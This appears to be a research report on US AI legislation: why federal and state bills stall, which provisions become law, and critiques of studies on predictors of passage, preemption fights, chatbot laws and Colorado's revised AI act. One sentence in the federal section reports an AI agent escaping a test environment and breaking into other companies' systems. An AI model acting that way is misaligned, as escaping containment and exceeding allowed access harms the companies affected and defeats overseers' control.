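Khan and colleagues then tested which features of a bill predict stalling. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changes the odds of stalling, with a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero to limit overfitting in a small sample. The 12 predictors were eight topics, the number of sponsors, the first sponsor's party, whether the sponsorship was bipartisan, and the chamber where the bill began. The team trained the model on 80% of the bills and repeated the analysis on 100 random resamples to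 estimate the uncertainty.

The number of sponsors was the only statistically significant predictor of whether a bill stalled (coefficient 0.81, p = 0.027). Bills with more sponsors were *more* likely to stall, and each one-unit increase multiplied the odds of stalling by about 2.2. The unit is presumably a rescaled measure, because if it were a single sponsor, ten extra sponsors would multiply the odds by about 3,000. The paper's suggested explanation is that broader coalitions lead to more debate, which slows bills down.

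The result for sponsors is weaker than its p-value of 0.027 suggests. If sponsors made no difference, an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up about 3% of the time. But a model with 12 predictors has 12 chances to produce such a result by luck. The paper reports using a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With 12 tests the threshold is 0.0042, so a p-value of 0.027 is not statistically significant.

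The printed p-values are probably uncorrected. Correction would have multiplied each value by 12, and the largest printed value is 0.83, so all 12 original values would have been below 0.07. That is implausible for predictors whose estimated effects are mostly small and uncertain.

There is also a problem with the model's comparison. If "stalling" means the 89 bills stuck in committee, then 54 of the other 57 bills in the table also failed, so the model mostly distinguishes one kind of failure from another. If it means every bill that reached no outcome, only four bills are left to compare them with, far too few to support 12 predictors.

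Even a solid correlation would have a simpler explanation than too much debate. Members can keep adding their names to a bill while it sits in committee, so stalling may increase the number of sponsors. A bill that nobody cares about is also more likely to have few sponsors and end up in the "no action" group. The study's estimate for bipartisan sponsorship points towards less stalling, but with a p-value of 0.57 it is not evidence of an effect.

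Most AI bills in Congress never got out of committee. That is true of bills generally, and it doesn't show why the committees failed to act. The paper recommends dedicated AI committees, which might help if existing ones lack time or expertise but would do little if the leadership opposes the bills.

*Bridge the Gaps between AI Development and Regulation*, a 2026 position paper, nevertheless repeats the 4.23% figure and applies it to all AI-related bills in Congress since 2017. A companion study of the states by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, puts the states' enactment rate at eight times the federal rate. That ratio is plausible despite the problems with the federal data. Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 give a ratio of about 12, and dividing MultiState's state rate for that year by Stanford HAI's federal rate gives about nine.

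### The ten-year moratorium

Must-pass bills can also carry proposals to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, a large budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws passed the House by a single vote. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the moratorium would have displaced every state law aimed specifically at AI and put "essentially nothing" in its place. Laws that apply to everyone, such as those against fraud, would have stayed in force.

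The budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it by simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. Everything in a reconciliation bill must affect the federal budget, so Senate Republicans rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband funding for the states.

The moratorium still failed. Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the original. Blackburn then withdrew from the deal and moved to strike the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

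The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption, since Cruz also voted to strike the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to block enforcement of the states' laws, this time through the defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

Republican leaders dropped that attempt too, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the proposal "controversial" and said both sides were holding firm. The NDAA passed without it, and Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. Being in a must-pass bill helps a provision that few people oppose, but opponents of a contested one can threaten to hold up the whole bill, which gives the bill's managers good reason to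 remove the provision.

### What became of the 2026 preemption bills

The moratorium offered its opponents almost nothing in return for losing state laws, and proposals in 2026 were meant to offer more. In March the White House asked Congress, in a legislative framework, to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would let states keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and control over zoning for data centres. But it would bar them from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development is inherently interstate.

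The most developed attempt at a compromise came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who favoured stronger oversight of AI. On 4 June 2026 they released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft for public comment, so neither chamber could vote on it (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). The draft combined federal rules for AI with a three-year preemption of state laws on the development of AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

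LawAI joked that the draft was a compromise that "everyone hates". It opposed passing the draft as written but said a version with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the preemption clause would stop states from passing even light rules on transparency and evaluation.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill covers the most advanced AI models and places heavier duties on larger developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the requirements.

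The new bill also preempts much less. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from Lori Trahan's office, it would preempt state laws only on the catastrophic risks it regulates, leaving those on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement in place. A state law like California's failed AB 412, on copyrighted training material, would presumably survive under the bill, though it might not have under the White House's framework. This account comes from a sponsor, but Public Knowledge opposed the draft and now backs the bill.

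How far to preempt state laws is probably the central difficulty for any general AI bill in Congress. Broad preemption loses members who want to protect state laws, but narrowing it makes the bill less appealing to members who want a federal law mainly to get rid of state ones and would otherwise prefer no new regulation. The Take It Down Act did not face this tradeoff.

The House numbers its bills in order, so by the time the FRONTIER Act was introduced as H.R. 9925, members had already introduced more than 9,900 others in the same Congress. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. As of September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action.

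Its sponsors had hoped that events would speed things up. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists several bills from that month on the security of advanced AI, including one by Senator Mark Warner to create a framework for testing models before release. Members can introduce a bill within days of an incident, but the incident doesn't necessarily create the agreement needed to pass it.

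McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that by mid-September Congress was more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed to a lack of consensus and to Trump's continued opposition to regulation. A few senators were still trying, but Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the November midterms was essentially gone. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure with a plausible chance by then was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

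The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its unfinished AI bills die with it.

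## Where do state AI bills stall, and what predicts passage?

Most state AI bills that fail do so in committee, before a floor vote. The most consistent finding from several research teams is that a bill is more likely to become law when its sponsor has support from co-sponsors, members of the other party or the governor. The teams disagree about whether wealth, education, neighbouring states or a well-staffed legislature makes a difference, and none of their methods can show what causes a bill to pass.

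### Committees and floor votes

North Carolina's House Bill 934 stalled even though two committees had approved it. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), the regulatory reform committee reported the bill favourably on 29 April 2025, and a judiciary committee approved a rewritten version a week later. The bill then went to the election law committee and stayed there without being voted down. One person interviewed for the study expected little action from the legislature and looked instead to an executive order and an AI leadership council, and bill counts don't include policy made through either.

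Khan and colleagues tried to measure where bills like this one stop, in the state study that also compared enactment rates with those in Congress. They analysed 1,419 AI bills from all 50 states, covering 2017 to 2026, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They used a two-stage hurdle model, which treats enactment as two separate steps. The first stage covers all the bills and estimates each one's chance of getting a floor vote. The second covers only the bills that got one and estimates their chance of becoming law. A bill's overall chance is the product of the two:

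**P(enacted) = P(floor vote) × P(enacted, given a floor vote)**

Suppose a typical bill has a 30% chance of reaching the floor and a 50% chance of becoming law once there, so its overall chance is 15%. Now suppose bipartisan support doesn't affect a bill's chance of reaching the floor but raises its chance of becoming law once there to 80%. Its overall chance rises to 24%. An ordinary regression on all the bills could find that nine-point difference, but it wouldn't show that all of it arises after the committee stage.

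Khan and colleagues found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and that "cross-party alignment" was the decisive factor in enactment.

The committee result could mean that specialist committees hold back more of the AI bills they receive, in which case sponsors should hope for a different committee. It could also mean that bills stall because they never reach a committee with the right expertise, in which case states should create more specialist committees. The word "barrier" fits the first reading better.

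Under either reading, the committee may not be the cause. Chamber leaders can send a bill they dislike to a committee that will hold it. A bill's subject also affects which committee gets it. A bill that makes AI developers liable for harm will probably go to a technology or judiciary committee, while one that pays for AI classes will go to an education committee. If the education bill gets a floor vote more often, that may just be because fewer people oppose it.

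The sample is also smaller than some trackers' lists. MultiState counted about 1,843 AI bills in 2024 and 2025 alone, so the results may not hold for the many bills that Khan and colleagues left out.

Researchers also lack a standard record of where each bill stopped. The University of Denver's *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker* draws on more than 1.4 million bills from Plural Policy, an organisation that collects legislative data. Plural's bulk files don't classify stages in a way that works across states, so the tracker uses NCSL's status labels instead. Anyone studying all 50 states has to build a scale of stages or borrow one, and borrowed labels can be wrong, as LegiScan's label for California's AB 412 is.

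*How Predictable is Your State?* (2018), a study of state legislation on all subjects, found that states differ in how often they give bills a floor vote, and that resolutions reach the floor much more often than bills. A study of AI bills has to allow for both differences. Otherwise, ordinary AI bills will look unusually successful in a state that votes on most of its bills, or on a list that includes resolutions.

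### Sponsors, parties and governors

In a 2025 Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim collected the full text of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025 and used logistic regression to find which features were associated with passage. Bills were significantly more likely to pass when their sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. A Democratic sponsor in California and a Republican one in Utah both have this advantage, so the sponsor's party alone is a poor predictor of passage.

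Bills with more co-sponsors also passed more often, though Khan, Rushdi and Akengin found weak evidence of the reverse in Congress. Co-sponsors may bring votes with them, but legislators also like to put their names on bills they expect to pass. A regression like Kim's can't separate the two explanations.

Kim finds that bills are more likely to pass when their sponsors belong to the party in power, while Khan and colleagues stress support across parties. Both could be right. The majority party usually controls the committees and the floor calendar, so its members can more easily get a vote on their bills. Support from the other party might matter more later, especially if that party holds the second chamber or the governor's office.

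However, bipartisan bills may be easier to pass because of their subjects. Kim found that they tended to deal with data privacy, the health workforce and administration. Democrats' bills focused on oversight and risk, and Republicans' on school curricula, safety and online content. A bill to train hospital staff, for example, may attract both parties and pass because hardly anyone objects to it.

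A bill can also stall when its sponsor belongs to the governor's party. In Florida, Republican Governor Ron DeSantis promoted proposals to stop AI systems from using customers' names, images or likenesses without their consent. The bills struggled in the state House, whose Republican speaker, Danny Perez, preferred to let federal regulators take the lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). A measure based on party labels would not capture this disagreement between Republicans.

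Neither party's states clearly lead in passing AI laws. Brennen found that by 1 July 2026, about 61% of the states where Republicans held both chambers and the governorship had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 69% of those where Democrats did. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) reported that 62% of the 219 signed bills in its 2025 figures came from states that Trump won in 2024. Trump won the same share of all states (31 of 50), so this figure doesn't show a Republican lead.

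Evidence from earlier years on whether party predicts passage is mixed. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) used NCSL's list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law, to model whether each state enacted an AI law in each year. States where Trump had won a larger share of the vote were less likely to introduce AI bills, but his share had no clear effect on enactment. Unified Democratic control of a state made no difference to introductions but was associated with more enactment, though only at a loose significance threshold (p < 0.10). These patterns may have changed, because the data come from a period when AI policymaking still "appeared bipartisan", according to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff).

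### Do richer and better-educated states fail more?

In 2026, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published two studies of how state conditions affect AI bills. Both used qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method for comparing a fairly small number of cases. The researchers score every state on each condition, such as high income or a Democratic governor, and then look for combinations shared by states with a given outcome. Several different combinations can lead to the same outcome. A standard regression instead estimates the separate effect of each factor.

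Each combination gets a "coverage" score, which is roughly the share of the outcome that it accounts for. Suppose 20 states introduce few AI bills and 15 of them lean Republican. Leaning Republican then has 75% coverage (15 ÷ 20). But if 27 states lean Republican in total, only 56% of them (15 ÷ 27) introduce few bills. This second figure is called "consistency" in QCA, and when it is low, a combination can have high coverage and still be a poor predictor.

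The earlier study, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), covered 385 bills. It linked a high number of AI bills to two main combinations: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fit both. It linked low numbers to a Republican-leaning electorate, or to an older population combined with either low income or a Republican governor.

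The authors infer two barriers from this: some states lack the capacity to write and administer AI rules, and others have the capacity but oppose regulation on ideological grounds.

Those barriers concern introductions, but a state can introduce few bills and pass many of them. Republican Utah, for example, is near the top of Stanford HAI's count of AI laws. The study also gives two different periods for its data, January 2023 to October 2025 and the 2025 session. Its sample is narrow in either case, because MultiState counted more than three times as many AI bills in 2025 alone.

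Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, turned to passage two months later. They used 386 bills, with outcomes as of 20 October 2025, and six conditions: income, success in reducing poverty, human capital (roughly, education and technical skills), the business environment, the governor's party and the electorate's leaning. They found four situations in which bills tended not to pass:

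- a weak business environment
- low human capital
- high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate
- a Democratic governor and a Republican-leaning electorate

They also found that richer and better-educated states had more failed bills and higher failure rates. They argue that rich states introduce so many bills that their legislatures become congested, and that educated states write more ambitious bills, which divide the groups affected. They also suggest that powerful technology companies may persuade legislators in rich Democratic states to stall. These explanations are plausible, but they are conjecture because none of the six conditions measures congestion, ambition or lobbying.

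Failure is also hard to define in the study because most of the 386 bills counted as "active", meaning they had neither passed nor failed. Of the 114 bills on responsible governance, 44 had passed, 64 were active and only six had failed. The failure rate for bills on transparency and trust was similarly low, at about 5%. Conclusions about why bills fail therefore depend on few cases.

Many of the bills labeled active were probably dead. Most legislatures had finished for the year by about then, and only about half the states let unfinished bills carry over to the next year. In the rest, unfinished bills fail when the session ends.

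Carryover could also explain which states had the most active bills. These included Democratic states with a Democratic governor and a strong business environment. Denford and colleagues suggest that these states face a conflict between protecting the public and keeping business happy. California fits the description but also has carryover, so the legislative calendar could produce the same pattern without such a conflict.

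There are also too few states for the number of conditions. If each condition is either high or low, six conditions give 64 possible combinations, so at least 14 have no example among the 50 states.

Kim's regression checks this with a different method and gives a result in the same direction. Bills were less likely to pass in states with a larger economy or higher education levels, but more likely to pass in states with a larger technology workforce. The results of Parinandi and colleagues appear to differ.

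| Study | What it tries to explain | Income or size of economy | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denford and colleagues | Outcomes of a state's AI bills | Higher income, more failures | More failures |
| Kim | Whether a bill passes | Larger economy, less passage | Less passage |
| Parinandi and colleagues | Whether a state enacts an AI law in a given year | Larger economy, more enactment; no clear effect of income | No clear effect |

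Much of the conflict over economic size may come from the second column. Suppose legislators in a large state introduce 100 AI bills, each with an 8% chance of becoming law, while those in a small state introduce ten, each with a 20% chance. The large state can expect eight laws and the small state two. If the bills succeed or fail independently, the large state is almost certain to enact at least one, compared with an 89% chance for the small state. So a larger economy can lower each bill's chance of becoming law while raising the chance that the state enacts any AI law at all.

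Kim compared the bills' texts and found that legislators often reintroduced a bill in a later session or duplicated it within the same one. If legislators in rich states such as New York do this more often than legislators elsewhere, it would inflate those states' failure rates.

Parinandi and colleagues put more weight on economic conditions than on wealth. In their model of each state's first AI law, an extra percentage point of unemployment cut the odds of enactment by about 65%, and higher inflation was also associated with fewer laws. They argue that legislators don't want to seem inattentive to jobs when voters are worried about the economy.

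The pandemic is at least as good an explanation, since unemployment peaked in 2020, when many legislatures cut their sessions short. The inflation figure is national, so it is the same for every state in a given year and can't explain why one state acted while another didn't. The model also uses 15 predictors to explain at most 27 laws, so its estimates are fragile.

### Do states follow their neighbours?

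A state is more likely to enact AI laws if its neighbours have done so, according to preliminary results in UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. The researchers started with about 1,500 bills in NCSL's database and removed nearly 400 they judged unrelated to AI. That left 1,116 bills from 2020 to 2025, of which 175 (16%) became law.

Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect of neighbours, but their study was too small to rule one out. In the model of first laws, the estimate for having a neighbour with an AI law was 0.86, with a standard error of 0.94. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 2.7. Converted from log-odds, a neighbour's law could have cut a state's odds of passing a first AI law by more than half or multiplied them by about 15.

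The UC Davis result covers more laws, but most states began passing AI laws at about the same time. By Brennen's count, nearly all states enacted one in 2025, so by then almost every state had a neighbour with an AI law. Unless a model controls for the year, this shared trend will look like states copying their neighbours. Parinandi and colleagues controlled for it, and in the same model the odds of a first law rose about 19-fold each year. The UC Davis summary doesn't give the size of the neighbour effect or list the controls used.

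If legislators copy each other, their bills should have similar wording. Kim found some shared language across states but little reuse of text from other states' earlier sessions. Most of the similarity came from duplicate and reintroduced bills within the same state. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025, reports that bills often reuse and refine language from other bills.

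The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because a state can borrow a definition without copying a whole bill. Legislators can also borrow from any state, so sharing a border may matter little. Parinandi and colleagues also tested whether states followed others with similar politics, and found no significant effect there either.

### Does a professional legislature help?

State legislatures vary in what political scientists call legislative professionalism, meaning how long they meet, how well they pay their members and how much staff they have. It is often measured with the Squire index, which uses Congress as its benchmark. A more professional legislature should find it easier to handle a technical subject like AI.

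More professional legislatures seem to introduce more AI bills. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, compared 43 states in 2023–24 and found high counts in California, New York and Massachusetts, whose legislatures are among the most professional. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had one AI bill each. Virginia and Texas were clear exceptions. Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism but fifth for AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th for professionalism but seventh for AI bills.

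It's less clear that professionalism helps bills pass. Kim found that "institutional capacity" was associated with more enactment, but Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect of professionalism on introductions or enactment. In the supplement to their article, *State Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, they also modelled how far bills advanced, from introduction to the governor's approval. Bills advanced less far in more professional legislatures, though the result was only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

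Utah and North Dakota have two of the least professional legislatures in Langehennig's ranking, yet by Stanford HAI's count both have more than twice as many AI laws as the median state. California has the most professional legislature and the most laws. The pattern may be mixed because staff and time make it easier to write bills but also give opponents more chances to examine and amend them. Short sessions kill many bills but may also force quick decisions on those that leaders support.

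### Why these results don't show causes

Every study here compares AI bills only with other AI bills, so none shows whether a state that passes few of its AI bills also passes few of its other bills.

The studies also pool bills that have little in common. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that 62% were regulatory, while one in four was procedural, creating only a task force, study or report. If procedural bills pass more easily, and small Republican states mostly introduce those while large Democratic states mostly introduce regulatory ones, the difference in passage rates will look like an effect of state size or party in any model that ignores bill type.

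In the UC Davis data, the median time to enactment was ten months, with a range of four months to more than 18. A study that stops collecting data at the end of 2025 will therefore miss some 2025 bills that later become law, especially in states that carry bills over to the next year.

A median of ten months is surprisingly long, because the three states that passed the most AI laws in the UC Davis data, Texas, Maryland and Georgia, all have sessions lasting well under half a year. Either bills carried over between sessions in other states push the median up, or UC Davis measures to a later date, such as when a law takes effect. UC Davis also leaves California out of its top ten states for AI laws, while Stanford HAI puts it first. The top three states in the UC Davis data have 43 laws in total, fewer than the 62 that Stanford HAI counts for California alone. Because the trackers differ so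 much on which states pass the most AI laws, studies that use different trackers may lead to different conclusions about what predicts passage.

The second stage of the hurdle model has another problem, because committee chairs don't release bills at random. Suppose a chair releases only bills that have support from both parties or that the chamber's leaders badly want. Every one-party bill on the floor then has the leaders' backing, and most of these bills pass, so cross-party support looks less useful than it is. A chair who chose bills differently could make it look more useful than it is.

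Better evidence could come from changes within a single state. If a legislature created an AI committee halfway through a two-year session, researchers could compare similar bills from before and after, while the governor and most members stayed the same. Even then, legislators might have created the committee because they already wanted to pass more AI bills.

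## Which provisions survive into law?

Disclosure requirements in state AI bills usually become law, while outside audits, new liability for AI companies and a right for private citizens to sue them usually don't. By a rough estimate, bills on deepfakes become law about twice as often as the average AI bill. No state passed a new stand-alone law in 2025 on the broad use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing or credit. Colorado already had such a law but replaced it before it took effect.

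### Which types of bill pass?

In Denford and colleagues' data, bills on responsible governance had the highest pass rate. By 20 October 2025, 38.6% of the 114 governance bills had passed, compared with 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust. Denford and colleagues suspect that most governance bills are routine institution-building, which few legislators oppose.

About 80% of the transparency bills still counted as active, so their final passage rate could be higher. Nearly 30% of those active bills would have to pass for the rate to reach 38.6%. That is unlikely because many were probably already dead, so most of the gap looks real.

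Of the introduced state AI bills that Langehennig and Roney classified, about a quarter were procedural, such as those that only set up a study, and roughly 13% promoted AI. One might expect procedural bills to pass most easily. If legislators mostly passed the harmless bills, such bills should make up a larger share of the laws than of the bills introduced.

MultiState's breakdown of 144 laws from 2025 doesn't support the idea that most AI laws are studies. Of those laws, 19% contained no mandates, while about 38% of the bills in Langehennig and Roney's dataset were procedural or promotional. Adding the laws that bind only public bodies raises MultiState's share to 34%, which is still lower. The comparison is weak evidence because the two datasets cover different years and sort bills differently.

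The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) reports that 81% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 put no mandates on private AI companies. Many of these are deepfake laws, which often impose real restrictions, but mainly on the people who make or share the images.

### Do bills on intimate images pass?

In an earlier Brookings count, which Denford and colleagues summarise, bills against non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material were the most numerous type in 2025, but none had become law. This seems to conflict with MultiState's list, where deepfake laws were the largest group.

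The Brookings figure of zero can't hold for the whole year. Colorado's SB 25-288, signed in 2025, created criminal and civil liability for AI-generated intimate images, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026). Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, also mention a Michigan law on sexual deepfakes. They count 19 Texas bills on child safety and biometrics, a category that includes deepfakes. Five of them passed (26%). The Brookings count was a snapshot, so it was probably taken too early or relied on outdated status labels.

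No tracker gives a national pass rate for deepfake bills, but it can be roughly estimated from their share of all AI bills. The Free State Foundation (2026) reports 188 deepfake bills in 38 states by 20 March 2026, a little under a quarter of the roughly 800 bills on NCSL's list at the time. If the share was the same in 2025, about 280 of MultiState's 1,208 bills dealt with deepfakes. MultiState counted 67 deepfake laws, so the enactment rate would be about 24%, twice the 12% for all AI bills.

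That estimate combines data from two trackers and two years. It also covers all deepfakes, including those in election advertising, so the rate for intimate images alone could be higher or lower. Still, it is wrong to say that such bills rarely pass.

According to CAID, Colorado passed its three deepfake laws because the harms are easy to describe, the line between legal and illegal conduct is clear, and both parties supported the bills. The laws also restrict particular uses of AI, which gives the companies that build it less reason to object.

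### Government, health and discrimination

How often bills on government use of AI seem to pass depends on how they are categorized. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa report that these bills made up 20% of the AI bills in the University of Florida's review of 2025. Laws that bind only public bodies made up 15% of MultiState's total, so bills on government use may pass slightly less often than average, though the governance bills in the Brookings data passed far more often.

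New York accounts for part of the difference. Its legislators introduced more government-use bills than legislators in any other state, and few became law. Across the five most common topics, New York considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter. A topic popular with New York legislators will therefore have a low national pass rate, regardless of the bills' merits.

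The Future of Privacy Forum's October 2025 report gives each topic's share of the bills it tracked on rules for companies and describes the 20 that succeeded, so readers can compare proposed and successful bills using one tracker.

| Topic, 2025 | Share of bills | Share of the 20 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 4% | 25% (5) |
| Health | 9% | 20% (4) |
| Frontier models | 3% | 10% (2) |
| High-risk AI and automated decisions | 11–12% | no stand-alone law |

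The contrast between chatbot bills and high-risk AI bills is too large to be an accident, even though the numbers are small and nine of the 20 bills still needed a signature. "High-risk" bills cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Their main aim is usually to prevent algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse because of race, sex or another protected characteristic.

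About 24 such bills appeared in 2025. Nineteen never moved past introduction, and five got beyond one chamber. Virginia's HB 2094 reached the governor, who vetoed it. Cutting a bill's strongest clauses doesn't guarantee that the rest will pass. Connecticut's SB 2 began as a broad framework, and the state Senate passed a version that consisted mainly of transparency rules, but that version didn't become law.

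States added some rules on high-risk decisions by amending older laws. Connecticut revised its data privacy act, and Utah narrowed an existing AI disclosure law to high-risk interactions. But in 2026, Brennen saw a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination.

Narrower rules on the same kinds of decision have done better. By 1 July 2026, states including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington had enacted at least six new laws restricting how health insurers use AI. Brennen doesn't say how many such bills were introduced, so their pass rate is unknown. The 2025 health laws mostly barred AI from diagnosing patients or making treatment decisions on its own. They build on professional licensing, which states have long controlled.

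The Future of Privacy Forum also reports enactment rates for three broad groups of bills with direct duties for industry: 15% for those about a particular use of AI, 24% for those about a particular technology, and 26% for those about liability and accountability. The groups contain nine, ten and eight laws. That total of 27 exceeds the 20 enacted bills, so some laws must belong to more than one group.

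The 26% for liability is also easy to misread because it includes legal defences for companies and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. Republicans, who often sponsored bills of this kind, introduced fewer than a quarter of the AI bills in the report but nearly 41% of the bills that were signed.

### Chatbot laws

In under two years, states went from almost no regulation of companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user, to a standard set of rules. No state enacted a chatbot law in 2024. Five did in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026): California, Maine, New Hampshire, New York and Utah.

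Brennen counted more than 100 chatbot bills and 14 laws in 2026 by 1 July. The August version of *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), which includes only bills specifically about chatbots, listed 11 laws from that year. California enacted two more in September and New York one in October, bringing the total to at least 14 on the narrower definition and 17 on Brennen's.

By November, the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed nearly 126 bills from 37 states. The enactment rate for chatbot bills in 2026 is therefore about 11% to 13%, close to the 2025 average for all AI bills. In 2025, five of roughly eight or nine chatbot bills became law, a rate of over half.

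The pass rate can fall without legislators losing interest, because a state usually needs only one chatbot law a year, however many versions its members introduce. The 126 bills were spread across 37 states, an average of more than three per state, and 12 of those states (32%) enacted at least one in 2026. For a popular subject, the share of states that enact a law may be more informative than the share of bills that pass.

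The enacted laws are "more alike than they are different", according to *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). Fourteen of the 16 in the August tracker require regular disclosures, usually a reminder that the chatbot isn't human. Many require the reminder every three hours, or every hour for children. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies three other common themes: safeguards for minors, procedures for users in crisis, and bans on misrepresenting a chatbot as a licensed professional.

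The parties disagree most about age verification and parental supervision. Brennen found that bills with Republican support tended to have stronger versions of both. Despite this disagreement, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had enacted chatbot or similar laws by July.

California and New York have since gone well beyond requiring disclosure. California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September 2026, requires chatbot operators to assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits. It also sets default limits on how long a child can chat. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, describe the law's assessment and audit duties as unique in the country.

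SB 1119 amends a 2025 law, SB 243, which relied on disclosures and safety protocols. A count of surviving clauses at the end of 2025 would have included no audit duty for chatbots. Legislators can pass a modest law and strengthen it the following year, so a missing clause may still be added later.

New York's law, signed on 28 October, restricts how companies design chatbots for users under 18. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features, including claims to have emotions, flattery, and messages that encourage secrecy. The attorney general can sue for damages and ask a court to shut down the chatbot. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum warned that some categories are so broad that it's hard to tell ordinary conversation from illegal behaviour.

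### Colorado: from preventing discrimination to explaining decisions

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law. It required developers of high-risk AI systems and deployers (the businesses that use them) to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments, and the law required some notices to consumers and the attorney general.

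Governor Jared Polis signed the law but objected to its "complex compliance regime" and asked for changes. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 in a special session in August 2025. A working group of businesses, consumer groups, hospitals and schools then agreed unanimously on a replacement, which Polis's office published in March 2026. Meanwhile, the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being.

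Senators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. The House passed it 57–6 on 9 May, and the Senate approved the final text 34–1 on 12 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it two days later, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the notices to the attorney general. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation, including known limitations and categories of training data. Deployers must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them.

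The 2024 act would have required an employer that uses software to rank job applicants to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The new act requires the employer to tell applicants about the software in advance and send a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

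The revision therefore removed most of the preventive work and added some rights for individuals. These rights help people who suspect that something went wrong, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision. Discrimination often shows up only when many applicants are compared, and an impact assessment could have compared thousands.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new act. Until 2030, a company that breaks it normally gets 60 days to fix the problem first. The act creates no private right to sue, but people can still bring claims under older anti-discrimination laws. The act requires courts to divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids contract terms that would shift a company's own liability for discrimination onto the other party.

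### Texas: a new bill with fewer duties

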